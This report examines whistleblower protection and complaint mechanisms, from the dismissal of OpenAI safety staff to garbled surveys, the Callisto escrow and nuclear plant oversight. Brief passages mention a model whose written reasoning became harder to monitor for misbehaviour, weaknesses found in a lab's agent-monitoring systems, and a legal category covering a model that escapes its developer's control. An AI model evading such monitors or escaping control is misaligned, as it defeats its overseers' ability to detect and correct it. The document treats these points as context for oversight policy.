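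| Balesni | Sharing material outside OpenAI while working on joint commitments with other AI companies | Board members and senior executives knew of the work. He consulted his managers and removed sensitive details | The material he sent, and his managers' replies |

Balesni's project was about monitorability, the extent to which people can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning an AI model writes out as it works. On 1 September The Information had published an article about concerns that a technique in OpenAI's Astra model made the model harder to monitor. All three deny being the source. They say the leak damaged their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention rumours about a memo to the board, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them.

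### What nobody outside has established

OpenAI and Korbak could both be telling the truth, since he could have lost his job over how he talked to METR and also have broken a rule by talking that way. They disagree about whether the rule was clear at the time. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and his colleagues wrote that the company was still developing policies for an unprecedented investigation. A dated copy of the rules would settle much of this, but neither side seems to have published one.

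OpenAI has also spoken about the three as a group, though their cases have little in common. Accidentally clicking on an email is different from sending documents to another company, and OpenAI might be right about only some of them.

It is also uncertain whether the dismissals were retaliation. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) summarizes the three employees' allegation that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. OpenAI denies this. In their letter, none of the three describes making a formal complaint and then losing their job over it. It would help to know whether OpenAI treated other employees the same way for similar breaches, especially those who worked on products and had no dealings with evaluators.

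Employers usually have good reasons to say little about a dismissal, including the employee's privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. Privacy matters less here, since all three have described the events themselves. But the details might be sensitive, for example if the case depended on an unreleased design. To protect them, OpenAI could let an outside lawyer read the files and publish a short finding on each person. The oversight bodies that received the letter could ask for such a review, but none seems to have done so publicly.

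The three say that the abrupt firings and the rumours have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They are well placed to hear from those colleagues, but they also have an interest in the claim. By their count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a public petition a few months earlier asking for help to pace AI development, so many staff were willing to put their names to a safety concern before October. OpenAI could compare the number of reports to its hotline before and after the dismissals. A fall would be consistent with fear, but it could also mean that there was less to report once the investigation was over.

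### A reasonable rule that discourages reports

An AI company needs to keep some things secret. A thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could run the model without any safeguards. A description of an unfixed security flaw helps attackers. Safety researchers see a lot of this material, and exempting them from secrecy rules would make them an obvious target for spies. Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearer rules, not fewer, for how staff may work with outside groups.

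Good evidence of a safety failure is usually confidential, so the better the evidence in a report, the more clearly the report breaks confidentiality rules. Someone who says only that testing seemed rushed breaks no rule, but outsiders can't check her claim unless she also sends them the test log, which would mean sharing sensitive information.

This can happen even if the company has no bad intent. If busy staff often share a little more than the policy allows, managers who investigate someone they already distrust will sometimes find a breach, and they may sincerely believe it is the reason for the dismissal. Colleagues who see a safety researcher dismissed but hear no details can only guess which of their own emails would look as bad. The careful ones will then send fewer emails, and will hold back some that an evaluator needed.

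A company could reduce this effect without giving up secrecy. It could list what staff may show an evaluator, name someone who will answer questions within a day, and give a warning for a first breach made in good faith. It could still fire anyone who sold secrets or passed a model's weights to a stranger.

Federal law already makes a small exception of this kind. A person who shows a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law, is immune from liability under trade-secret law. The exception would not protect someone who showed the same document to METR, or someone who reported conduct that was dangerous but legal.

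### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied people who reported wrongdoing despite such risks. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews and news reports.

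At least 26 of the 30 (87%) appeared to have some moral motive. At least a third also had a grudge, so a manager can infer little from a complainant's bitterness about whether the complaint is true. Money played a part in 27% of cases, although only four people used a legal process that could have paid them.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The figure is a range because 17 cases had clear evidence of retaliation and some others had too little information to tell. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). Four people received death threats. Whistleblowing hurt the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

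Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organization and half to someone outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. Cheung followed this pattern, going first to Balwani and later to a federal agency.

These figures are a poor guide to what would happen to an ordinary employee. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only people who got a report heard, and that it favours famous cases. Retaliation makes a better news story, so a list of well-known whistleblowers probably overstates it. The bias affects the figures on the move to outside recipients even more, because an engineer whose manager listens and quietly fixes the fault never makes the list. The study therefore cannot show how often internal reporting works. Research that does not depend on famous cases has also found that whistleblowers turn to outsiders over time, which gives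 the pattern some support.

The sample is also so small that, even if it were unbiased, 17 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 75%. The 28% rate in the Michigan survey concerned harassment complaints, but that survey did not select people for being famous, and the true risk for an AI researcher could easily be closer to 28%.

The median employer in the sample also had about 38,000 staff. AI is a much smaller field, and Beri and Baker expect its close ties to worsen the social consequences of reporting. Social pressure was already a deterrent in at least 47% of their cases.

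They recommend a government office for AI whistleblowers that would take anonymous tips, advise people who are unsure whether they have a case, and pay whistleblowers a share of any fine. The SEC pays 10–30%. California's new law caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a similar share of the largest fine would be $100,000 to $300,000. That would matter to a junior employee but would hardly compensate a senior researcher for losing a career at a frontier company.

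### What the law now protects

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., June 2025) named whistleblower protection as one of three main ways to learn what AI companies are doing. California's governor had asked for the report after vetoing an earlier AI bill. In September 2025 he signed a new one, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only a few developers have done. Its whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant or recruiter who found a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts.

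The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few things, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The law doesn't cover harassment or most lesser safety failures.

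Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and report the disclosures every quarter to their officers and directors, except any who are accused. The monthly update is a sensible requirement, because at Harvard and CEA complaints sat in files for long periods and nobody had to explain why.

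SB 53 protects certain employees when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over them or to investigate. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or evaluators, so it would probably not have protected Korbak if he had given METR evidence of a catastrophic risk without permission.

Some of a company's safety duties are also vague, which can make neglect hard to report. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined for breaking it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing important steps. If a company said only that it "may consider"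 a step and then skips it, an employee has no violation to report. Some companies may have tightened their frameworks since.

The European Union offers a broader route. In November 2025 its AI Office opened an online tool through which people who work with a provider of AI models can report breaches of the EU's AI Act. They can stay anonymous and exchange messages with officials through a secure inbox. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower law has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former staff, and in some circumstances people who go public after official channels have failed. Engineers in the United States can use the tool too, but EU law may do little to protect them if an American employer fires them.

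No US federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would come closest to what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted. It would protect employees who report substantial dangers to public safety, even where no law forbids those dangers, and employees could not sign the protection away. The bill does not seem to have passed. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published in December 2026, describes three major bills that would regulate the companies themselves, none of which is law.

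State investigators, like the Theranos inspectors, may depend on insiders. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, one employee with access to the incident records could tell the state more than it has learned through its subpoenas.

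### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have also begun to allow embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

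Both companies have since made longer arrangements. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

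Korbak and his colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but the November agreement shows that it did not. They had also worried that OpenAI would give auditors much more limited access, and the agreement alone does not show whether it did.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. They think a company should redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and that evaluators should say when a redaction affects their conclusions. This last rule would require almost nothing of a company, and it would make it harder to hide an embarrassing finding by calling it sensitive. They also want serious concerns to go to the board or a similar body, and to a government agency if that fails.

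Unlike the federal inspectors Theranos faced, these evaluators work by agreement with the company and cannot shut anything down. They also do not oversee how a company handles staff complaints. They belong to the same small field as the people they assess. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, now one of OpenAI's four assessors, and an evaluator may hope to work at a frontier company later. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods in evaluators' contracts to protect company secrets. Periods long enough to stop evaluators from quickly joining the company they assess would also reduce this conflict of interest.

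Evaluators may still be the easiest outsiders for a worried employee to reach. They can interview staff and read internal messages, so she could raise a problem in a conversation the company had arranged, without deciding to become a whistleblower. But she has to know what she is allowed to tell them, and Korbak says he lost his job over conversations like these. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by promising in writing that staff may answer any question an embedded evaluator asks within the agreed scope. The evaluators would then be responsible for keeping the answers confidential.

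## Surveys that give deniability and systems that match complaints

California now requires large AI companies to run an anonymous reporting channel, but this doesn't help people who are afraid to use it. Many people in the cases so far kept quiet because they expected others to work out who had complained, or because they would have been the only one accusing someone better known. Researchers have designed a tool for each fear. Hard garbling is a survey method that records a random share of "no" answers as "yes", so a recorded "yes" doesn't prove that the respondent made a complaint. An information escrow keeps a complaint sealed, usually until a second person complains about the same individual.

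### The garment factories

A large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh suspected that it heard about only a fraction of its managers' mistreatment of workers. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed 2,245 workers from two of the company's plants by phone. About four in five of the workers were women, while more than 90% of the managers were men. A university research institute made the calls outside working hours, when workers could talk in private.

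Interviewers asked whether the worker's line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For each type, they read out examples and asked for a single yes or no, so nobody had to say which example applied. Some workers, chosen at random, answered directly. The others first heard that the system would always record a "yes" as "yes" but would sometimes record a "no" as "yes". The system switched 20% of "no" answers.

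The researchers also tried two other ways of making people feel safe. In some calls, the interviewer first chatted about family and hobbies to build trust. In others, the interviewer left out the questions about the worker's team and supervisor, so that a leaked answer would be harder to trace. The standard survey, the baseline in the first row of the table, used direct questions, skipped the chat and asked about the team.

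| | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in the standard survey | 1.5% | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| Rise with hard garbling | 290% | 271% | 45% |
| Rate across all versions with direct questions | 1.9% | 2.8% | 8.7% |
| Rate across all versions with hard garbling | 5.7% | 7.7% | 13.5% |
| Teams with at least one victim among those surveyed | 25% | 40% | 72% |
| Share of those teams with a second victim | 14% | 8% | 17% |

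Garbling added between four and five percentage points in each case. Threats started from a much higher rate, probably because workers found them easier to admit to, so their percentage increase was much smaller.

Neither of the other changes clearly helped. Chatting may have made women more willing to report sexual harassment and men less willing, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Leaving out the team questions may have slightly increased reports of physical harassment, but it also prevented any conclusions about individual supervisors. There were some signs that both measures worked better when combined with garbling.

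Confusion about the garbling does not seem to explain the higher rates. About 9% of the workers who heard the explanation got at least one of two check questions wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues recounted the answers of everyone who got one wrong as "no", garbling still added more than three and a half points to each rate. All the workers then answered another sensitive question, about supervisors obstructing requests for leave, without garbling. Workers from the garbled survey were no more likely to say "yes", so they had not simply become more trusting.

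But the script for garbling also told workers that the system made it "safe to report an issue". Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that this reassurance caused some of the effect. They suggest repeating the experiment with the same wording but only one guaranteed "yes" in every 100 answers.

Some of the extra complaints could be false, since an ambitious worker might accuse a supervisor to get the job. But garbling had no consistently larger effect on workers with at least eight years of schooling, which factories informally expect of supervisors. Nobody checked the answers against other evidence, so the experiment shows only that people became much more willing to say "yes". Given the stigma, though, it is hard to see why many of them would have lied.

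### Were the victims alone?

Boudreau and colleagues conclude that victims were often isolated, and that a rule requiring several complainants before an investigation would miss most cases. It would be a bad rule, but the last row of the table is weak evidence that victims were alone, because the team figures come from only about seven workers per team and the median team had 54 members. If 7.7% of workers would report sexual harassment, a team of 54 has about four such workers. A random sample of seven that included at least one of those four would include a second only about 18% of the time. The 8% estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with 18%.

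Teams usually had two supervisors, so the four might not all have the same harasser. Still, many workers who look isolated in the survey may have had a fellow victim whom nobody interviewed. For the same reason, the share of teams with at least one victim is probably well above 40%.

### Working back to the true rate

Garbling spoils individual answers but not the total, because the survey's designers know how much noise they added. Let p be the share of people who answer "yes" and g the share of "no" answers that the system switches. The recorded rate q then consists of everyone who said "yes" plus the switched part of everyone else:

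q = p + (1 − p)g = g + p(1 − g)

Rearranging gives the true rate:

p = (q − g)/(1 − g)

"True" here means the share of people who chose to answer "yes". It leaves out victims who said "no" even with the protection.

Suppose an organization has 50 staff, five of whom answer "yes", and g is 0.2. The system keeps those five answers and switches about nine of the other 45 to "yes", so it records about 14 "yes" answers, or 28%. Calculating (0.28 − 0.2)/0.8 recovers the 10% who actually answered "yes".

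A manager who got hold of the file would see 14 names, five of which (about 36%) belonged to people who had complained. Before seeing it, he could only have put the chance that any given person had complained at 10%, so the protection is only partial. But if he punished all 14, nine would be people who had said nothing against him. People could no longer keep themselves safe by saying "no", so threats would be much less effective.

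The estimate is imprecise because the number of switched answers varies by chance. This alone gives the 10% figure a standard error of 6.7 points. Two standard errors around it run from below zero to 23%, so a director could not tell a healthy workplace from a terrible one. More noise would protect people better but make the estimate less precise. With g at 0.5, only 18% of recorded complaints would be real, but the standard error would double to about 13 points.

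Pooling responses from ten such organizations would give a sample of 500 staff and cut the standard error to 2.1 points, for a range of roughly 6% to 14%. That is precise enough to show whether a field has a problem, though not which organizations have it. In AI safety, such a survey would need nearly half the field's full-time staff, but a large funder could probably arrange it.

An easier way to gain precision is for the system to choose in advance exactly ten of the 50 people and record "yes" for them whatever they say, rather than switching each answer by a separate draw. The only remaining uncertainty is how many of the ten would have said "yes" anyway, so the standard error falls to 2.1 points within a single organization. Boudreau and colleagues did something close to this, fixing two in every ten answers.

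Fixing the number removes some of the deniability. Anyone who knew about the ten and saw 14 recorded complaints could tell that at least four were real. In a team of five with one fixed answer, two recorded complaints would mean that at least one of those two people had spoken up. Boudreau and colleagues say that separate draws may be better where leaks are a serious danger. A small organization could fix the number across its whole staff and have an outsider release only the overall rate.

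### Who adds the noise

Survey researchers have used a version of this idea since the 1960s, but they relied on respondents to add the noise. A typical instruction is to roll a die in secret, say "yes" on a one or two, and otherwise tell the truth. But frightened people say "no" whatever they roll, and once everyone knows this, a "yes" looks incriminating again.

*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) reports laboratory tests in which hard garbling did better than direct questions, and the respondent-controlled method did better than theory predicted. However, a 2019 version concluded that organizations could not rely on the respondent-controlled method once people could learn from others' results.

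A weakness of hard garbling is that respondents must trust whoever runs the survey. In the factories, the interviewer heard each worker's real answer. One interviewer did not follow the procedure for entering answers, and the researchers had to discard about 100 interviews. In the invented fellowship case, a survey run by the operations manager who climbs with Theo would protect nobody. An outside firm could instead use an online form that garbles answers before storing them, and publish the form's code.

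A director learns from such a survey that about 10% of staff report harassment, but not who needs help or whom to investigate. The figure is still useful for challenging leaders who believe they have no problem. Organizations could use the same technique to ask whether staff have seen anyone misreport a safety test, but five people who saw one incident would count as five complaints.

### Acting without exposing the reporter

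Suppose a company investigates a manager only when someone complains. The manager tells his assistant that he will ruin her career if anyone ever investigates him. If she complains and investigators arrive, he will know she talked, even if the company kept her complaint confidential.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2018), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, make this argument formally. An organization that responds too readily to reports makes threats more effective, because the manager can tell from its response whether his threat worked. Potential reporters foresee this and stay silent. So besides keeping complaints secret, the organization must sometimes act when nobody has complained.

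A fellowship with 100 mentors could give complainants deniability through routine reviews, in which an outsider interviews a mentor's fellows. If fellows have complained about five mentors, the programme reviews those five and a random fifth of the other 95, which makes 24 reviews. About one in five of the mentors under review would then be there because of a complaint. The extra 19 reviews would cost money and might reveal unreported problems.

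In the theory, the organization may also ignore some complaints at random, which makes its actions even less revealing. Ignoring a complaint is hard to defend to someone who has reported an assault. At least where complaints are rare, the organization can protect reporters by adding random reviews instead.

Silence is also hard to interpret, because complaints may stop when a manager reforms or when his threats become more frightening. Boudreau and colleagues point out in their 2024 slides that managers might respond to garbling with harsher retaliation, and that workers might learn to accuse good managers falsely. Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose starting with little enforcement and a lot of cover, then adding cover until people are willing to complain. The organization then increases enforcement while keeping the cover in proportion to it.

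For example, it might start by reviewing 10% of reported managers and 2% of the rest, then raise these rates to 50% and 10%. Reported managers are five times as likely as the others to be reviewed at either stage, so a review reveals no more than before about whether someone reported the manager. The garment experiment tested only the first part, getting people to complain. Nobody seems to have tested the second part in a real workplace.

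Random action inevitably affects some innocent people, so the action has to be mild. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), a summary by the researchers, suggests sending a manager on a training course or giving him a more thorough annual review. Dismissal would require a separate investigation.

### Complaints that wait for a second

Deniability does little for someone who wants a particular man stopped but doesn't want to be the only one accusing him. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed a system for such people. A victim gives her complaint to a trusted intermediary, with instructions to tell nobody it exists unless someone else names the same man, and in that case to pass it on.

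Ayres and Unkovic give two reasons why people avoid being the first to complain. A lone accuser is easier to discredit and punish. She may also be unsure that what happened was wrong, and hearing that others objected to the same behaviour would resolve her doubt. Many of the German medical students in Vogt's survey stayed silent because of such doubt, so this second reason may matter more than it seems.

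An escrow should also make complaints more credible. After a public accusation, investigators have to ask whether later accusers are copying the first or reinterpreting old events because of it. People who file separately and in secret cannot copy one another unless they have already talked.

Ayres and Unkovic looked at places where people already used conditional disclosure, and the results varied widely. In 2004, 773 people at Yale entered 5,143 secret crushes into a dating system that revealed only mutual interest, and it matched 856 couples. Nebraska let people in lawsuits deposit secret settlement offers in escrow. They made 252 offers, but only one case settled.

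### Callisto

Callisto, an American non-profit that Jess Ladd founded in 2011, later built an escrow for reports of sexual assault at universities. In the early version, a student could save a time-stamped record, send it to her university, or have the university notified only if another student named the same person.

Callisto's site had 3,528 visitors in 2018–19, according to the New York Health Foundation, which funded some of this work. Visitors created 280 records and put 87 of them into the matching system, and university officials received more than 30 reports directly. The foundation does not make clear how many of the 87 found a match.

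Callisto had difficulty working with universities. Contract delays with three New York institutions forced it to start with two others. Some administrators saw little use in matching because they thought offenders might come from outside the university. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) write in an article on Callisto's design that universities put their reputations ahead of survivors, and Callisto's chief executive told them that "schools are part of the problem".

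By its own count, Callisto had reached more than half a million students on 38 campuses by 2022. It then stopped depending on universities to adopt the system, and since October 2023 anyone in the United States with an active .edu email address has been able to open an account in the new version, Callisto Vault. Callisto Vault was still operating in 2026, and West Virginia University was among the institutions recommending it.

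Callisto explains on its website how matching works:

1. The survivor enters the state where the incident happened, her contact details, and something that identifies the offender, such as a phone number, email address or social media account.
2. The system encrypts the entry, so that not even Callisto's staff can read it.
3. If two entries name the same identifier, a "legal options counselor" receives both and checks them.
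4. The counselor contacts each survivor separately and explains what she could do. The survivors decide whether to meet, report or do nothing.

The third step includes a check partly because, according to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger, offenders often enter their own social media accounts, presumably to find out whether anyone has named them. Without a counselor in between, the system could give an offender his victim's contact details.

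Requiring an exact identifier prevents confusion between people with the same name, but the system might never match two women who knew the same man through different accounts. A match puts two people in a better position to go to someone with power over the offender. The counselor has no such power, so a match alone does not surface a complaint in the sense used here.

There is little evidence on Callisto's results. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger repeat a claim by Callisto that early users were six times as likely to report and three times as likely to seek support. People who look for a reporting tool are already more inclined to report, so much of that difference probably isn't due to Callisto. The organization quotes an anonymous survivor whose match revealed that the man had harmed others too, so matches do happen, but it does not seem to have published how many it has made or what they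 led to. Culture of Respect's *Callisto Vault*, a directory entry for universities, classes the evidence for the programme as "Emerging".

For AI safety, the main limitation is that users need a university email address. A doctoral student could record a mentor at a non-profit as an offender, because offenders need not have any link to a university. If the same mentor had also harassed a colleague at the non-profit, that colleague could not open an account without a university address, so the Vault could not match their complaints. Callisto planned a version for professional industries in 2018, but the Vault is still restricted to people in higher education.

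### How often entries would match

Suppose one victim has filed, and the same man has k other victims, each of whom files with probability d, independently of the others. Her entry stays unmatched only if all k of them fail to file, so the chance of a match is:

1 − (1 − d)^k

If d is 10%, once she has filed she has a 19% chance of a match if there are two other victims and a 61% chance if there are nine. A programme choosing between an escrow and ordinary reporting needs to know the chance that at least two of all the victims file. The table compares that chance with direct reporting at 6%, about the rate the National Academies gave for graduate students.

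| Victims in total | A given entry finds a match (d = 10%) | At least two victims file (d = 10%) | At least one reports directly (6% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 3% | 17% |
| 10 | 61% | 26% | 46% |

An escrow that replaced direct reporting would therefore catch fewer offenders unless it made victims much more willing to come forward. To catch as many, it would need about 26% of victims to file when an offender had three victims, and about 15% when an offender had ten. An escrow used only by people who would otherwise have said nothing would catch more offenders without losing any, but in practice it would also attract some people who would otherwise have reported directly.

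Ayres and Unkovic recognize this danger and want depositors to remain free to complain openly at any time. They think an escrow works best where people rarely report misconduct and offenders usually have several victims. The case of Jorge Domínguez, who has at least 18 alleged victims at Harvard, fits that description well.

A man with one victim would be safer with an escrow in place, because she might file there instead of complaining to someone who could act. Frances Lorenz could have waited forever for a second complaint about Riley. The people running an escrow could tell each depositor at the start that many complaints never match, and ask her once a year whether she wants to go ahead alone.

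Waiting for a match can be harmful even when one comes. If a man harms one new person a year and each has a 10% chance of filing, the second entry comes ten years after the first on average. Meanwhile, he can carry on, messages disappear and legal deadlines pass. A time-stamped record preserves the first woman's account but doesn't protect the people he meets next.

### When two complaints mislead

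Two matching complaints are strong evidence if the people who made them had no contact. In a close-knit community, they may well have been in contact. Both women may have heard the same story about a man through a whisper network before either filed, and an ambiguous remark sounds worse from someone with a bad reputation. Two friends could also agree to file together. In either case, investigators using the escrow would see two seemingly independent complaints.

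Prominent people are also more likely to be matched by chance. Suppose 1% of the people who deal closely with an innocent mentor file a mistaken or exaggerated complaint. A mentor with ten such contacts has a 0.4% chance of receiving at least two complaints, while one with 100 has a 26% chance. The 1% is illustrative, and most real matches might still be justified. But someone who has run a programme for years is far more likely than a newcomer to reach a fixed threshold of two complaints.

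A match should therefore lead to an inquiry rather than be treated as a finding. The investigator should ask each complainant separately what she had heard about the man before she filed, and from whom. The investigator should then compare the two accounts on details missing from the rumours, such as the wording of a message or the pretext for a meeting. This would give an innocent man a fair chance of being cleared, and a complainant who had heard the rumours could still be believed based on details only she knew.

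## A nuclear plant under outside supervision: Millstone, 1996–1999

Garbled surveys and escrows are meant for people who are afraid to complain. At Millstone, a nuclear power station with three reactors in Waterford, Connecticut, many workers complained anyway. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, received an average of 42 allegations a year about the plant over roughly a decade. The operator, a subsidiary of Northeast Utilities, repeatedly studied why it handled workers' concerns badly but changed little. In October 1996 the NRC ordered the operator to hire an outside overseer and show improvement before restarting any reactor.

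### Studies that changed nothing

In August 1991 an internal task group reported a lack of respect and trust between employees and managers. In May 1995 an outside evaluator hired by the company found that much of the old culture had survived. According to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), the company's own reviews found that managers tended to punish rather than reward employees who raised safety concerns. An NRC review group then went through ten years of files and reached much the same view, writing that "none of the findings of this team are new" in a summary released with the order (NRC, 1996).

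The group found that most of the concerns had little bearing on safety, though a few proved significant. Managers who hear many minor complaints can easily come to see the people making them as a nuisance. The group criticized the NRC's own staff for similarly treating allegations as a burden that distracted from more important work, and for under-reacting to claims of retaliation.

An NRC case file describes one worker who wrote to an executive that the company's answers to several concerns were unsatisfactory. The worker later took the concerns to the company's reporting programme and to the NRC. Paul Blanch, who had complained of discrimination at Millstone, left and later returned as a consultant to the reporting programme. He told the NRC that its process was usually a "no win situation" for the individual and that most people who made allegations ended up banished.

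In January 1996 the company dismissed 104 employees. The NRC's Inspector General later questioned how the agency had handled retaliation complaints from some of them, and the NRC's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999) announced that a judge would lead a new inquiry. An NRC archive entry (2024) lists a notice of violation over the demotion of two supervisors, in a case that apparently dates from 1996. The notice cites the conclusions of an independent review team, probably the judge's, which reported in March 1999, so the supervisors apparently waited about three years for a finding.

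### How the NRC chose the overseer

The company had shut all three reactors by the end of March 1996 because of technical and design problems. That June the NRC put them in a category that needed the commissioners' permission to restart. The October order added the treatment of workers to the list of things the company had to fix. Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, describes how the NRC approved an overseer:

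1. In December 1996 the company proposed a firm called Little Harbor Consultants.
2. NRC staff read the team members' résumés, interviewed each of them at length by phone and checked that none had worked on Millstone projects.
3. The company and the consultants certified under oath that they were financially independent of each other.
4. The NRC gave conditional approval in April 1997 and final approval in August.
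5. Little Harbor wrote a plan for its work, which the NRC approved in July.

The company paid Little Harbor, which gave the consultants a conflict of interest. Their contract limited this by barring them from any other work for Northeast Utilities until 12 months after the oversight ended. *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999) says the clause was meant to keep the consultants from writing favorable reports in the hope of more business.

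The NRC approved a plan almost nine months after issuing its order. The consultants started work before then, on the understanding that they might have to redo some of it.

### What the overseer could see and do

The order gave Little Harbor's staff "unfettered site access". They could attend meetings, read case files, interview workers and investigate alleged retaliation themselves. John Beck, Little Harbor's president, told commissioners that the company had never refused his team information, a meeting or a conversation (NRC, *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight*, 1999).

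Little Harbor's consultants had to send their findings to the company and the NRC at the same time, so managers could not soften a report before the regulator saw it. The company had to answer every recommendation. By April 1998 the consultants had made about 111, and the company had answered all but four. The consultants had accepted 67 of the answers and were still evaluating the other 40. They wanted to keep monitoring 24 of the 67 they had accepted.

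Little Harbor was not supposed to become another place for workers to file safety concerns. If a worker brought it one, it first encouraged the worker to tell the company, and then to tell the NRC. If the worker would do neither, Little Harbor had to report the concern to the NRC. It had to limit who learned the worker's name but could not withhold it from the NRC.

Little Harbor presented its findings at nine public meetings near the plant between May 1997 and April 1998. It also published quarterly reports, but the first was poor because it mostly referred readers to slides from the meetings. The NRC's *Little Harbor Consultants, Inc. Oversight of NNECO Programs for Handling Employee Concerns* (1998) criticized this and the firm's failure to keep track of the company's answers. Little Harbor corrected both problems.

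### Reviewing punishments before they happen

The company expanded its concerns programme from three or four full-time staff to about 25. It took complaints about sexual harassment as well as nuclear safety, so a worker did not have to decide which office to approach.

Retaliation did not stop at once. In the summer of 1997 managers took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves. The company later judged the action inappropriate and reversed it. Little Harbor investigated that case, as well as disciplinary actions in the training department. It also reported in July that the new programme did not always follow its manual and that some employees had lost confidence in the programme.

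In response to the two disputes, the company set up an Executive Review Board. Before a manager could reprimand, suspend, demote or dismiss anyone, the board had to consider whether the person was being punished for raising a concern, and whether colleagues might be frightened into silence. It handled more than 734 cases in 1998. In early 1999, the board made managers reconsider a decision about whom to release from a project because a contract manager had not followed the agreed process.

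The board consisted of company managers, so it was not independent. But it acted while the person still had a job, whereas an investigator who upholds a retaliation complaint three years later cannot easily restore the person's career.

### The figures

Callan supplies the counts up to February 1998, and company and NRC officials gave most of the later figures at the January 1999 hearing.

| | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 |
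|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns filed with the company | 96 | 199 | 47 in January and February |
| Of these, upheld by April 1998 | 53 (55%) | 109 (55%) | Not given |
| Allegations made to the NRC | 71 | 74 | 10 in January and February, then under one a month in the second half |
| Upheld, of those the NRC had closed | 14 of 50 (28%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | Not given |
| Average age of internal concerns under investigation | Not given | Not given | Over 50 days in the first half, under 32 in the second |
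| Users who would use the programme again | Not given | Not given | 88% in spring, about 83% at the end of the year |

Concerns filed with the company doubled in 1997, but the share upheld stayed at 55%, so the extra concerns were as well founded as the earlier ones. Many workers had probably been keeping valid concerns to themselves, although the repair work also gave them more to report. The ratio of concerns taken to the company to those taken to the NRC is more useful than either total. It rose from 1.4 in 1996 to 2.7 in 1997 and 4.7 in early 1998.

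In a survey at the end of 1998, 89% of workers said they would raise a concern with their managers. If that share held across about 2,600 workers, the number who answered a site survey the year before, nearly 290 would not. The answers may also have been too favourable, because workers knew that the NRC was considering such surveys in deciding whether to let the plant run, and many jobs depended on that decision.

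The officials gave no yearly count of the retaliation complaints that investigators upheld. Travers reports only that the number of retaliation cases showed no sign of backsliding. The missing count is a serious gap because retaliation was half the reason for the order.

### What the company had to show

The company set itself four tests for restarting a reactor:

- Employees are willing to raise concerns.
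- Managers assess and resolve them effectively.
- The concerns programme deals with those that managers have not resolved.
- Managers find and fix the parts of the plant where people are afraid to speak.

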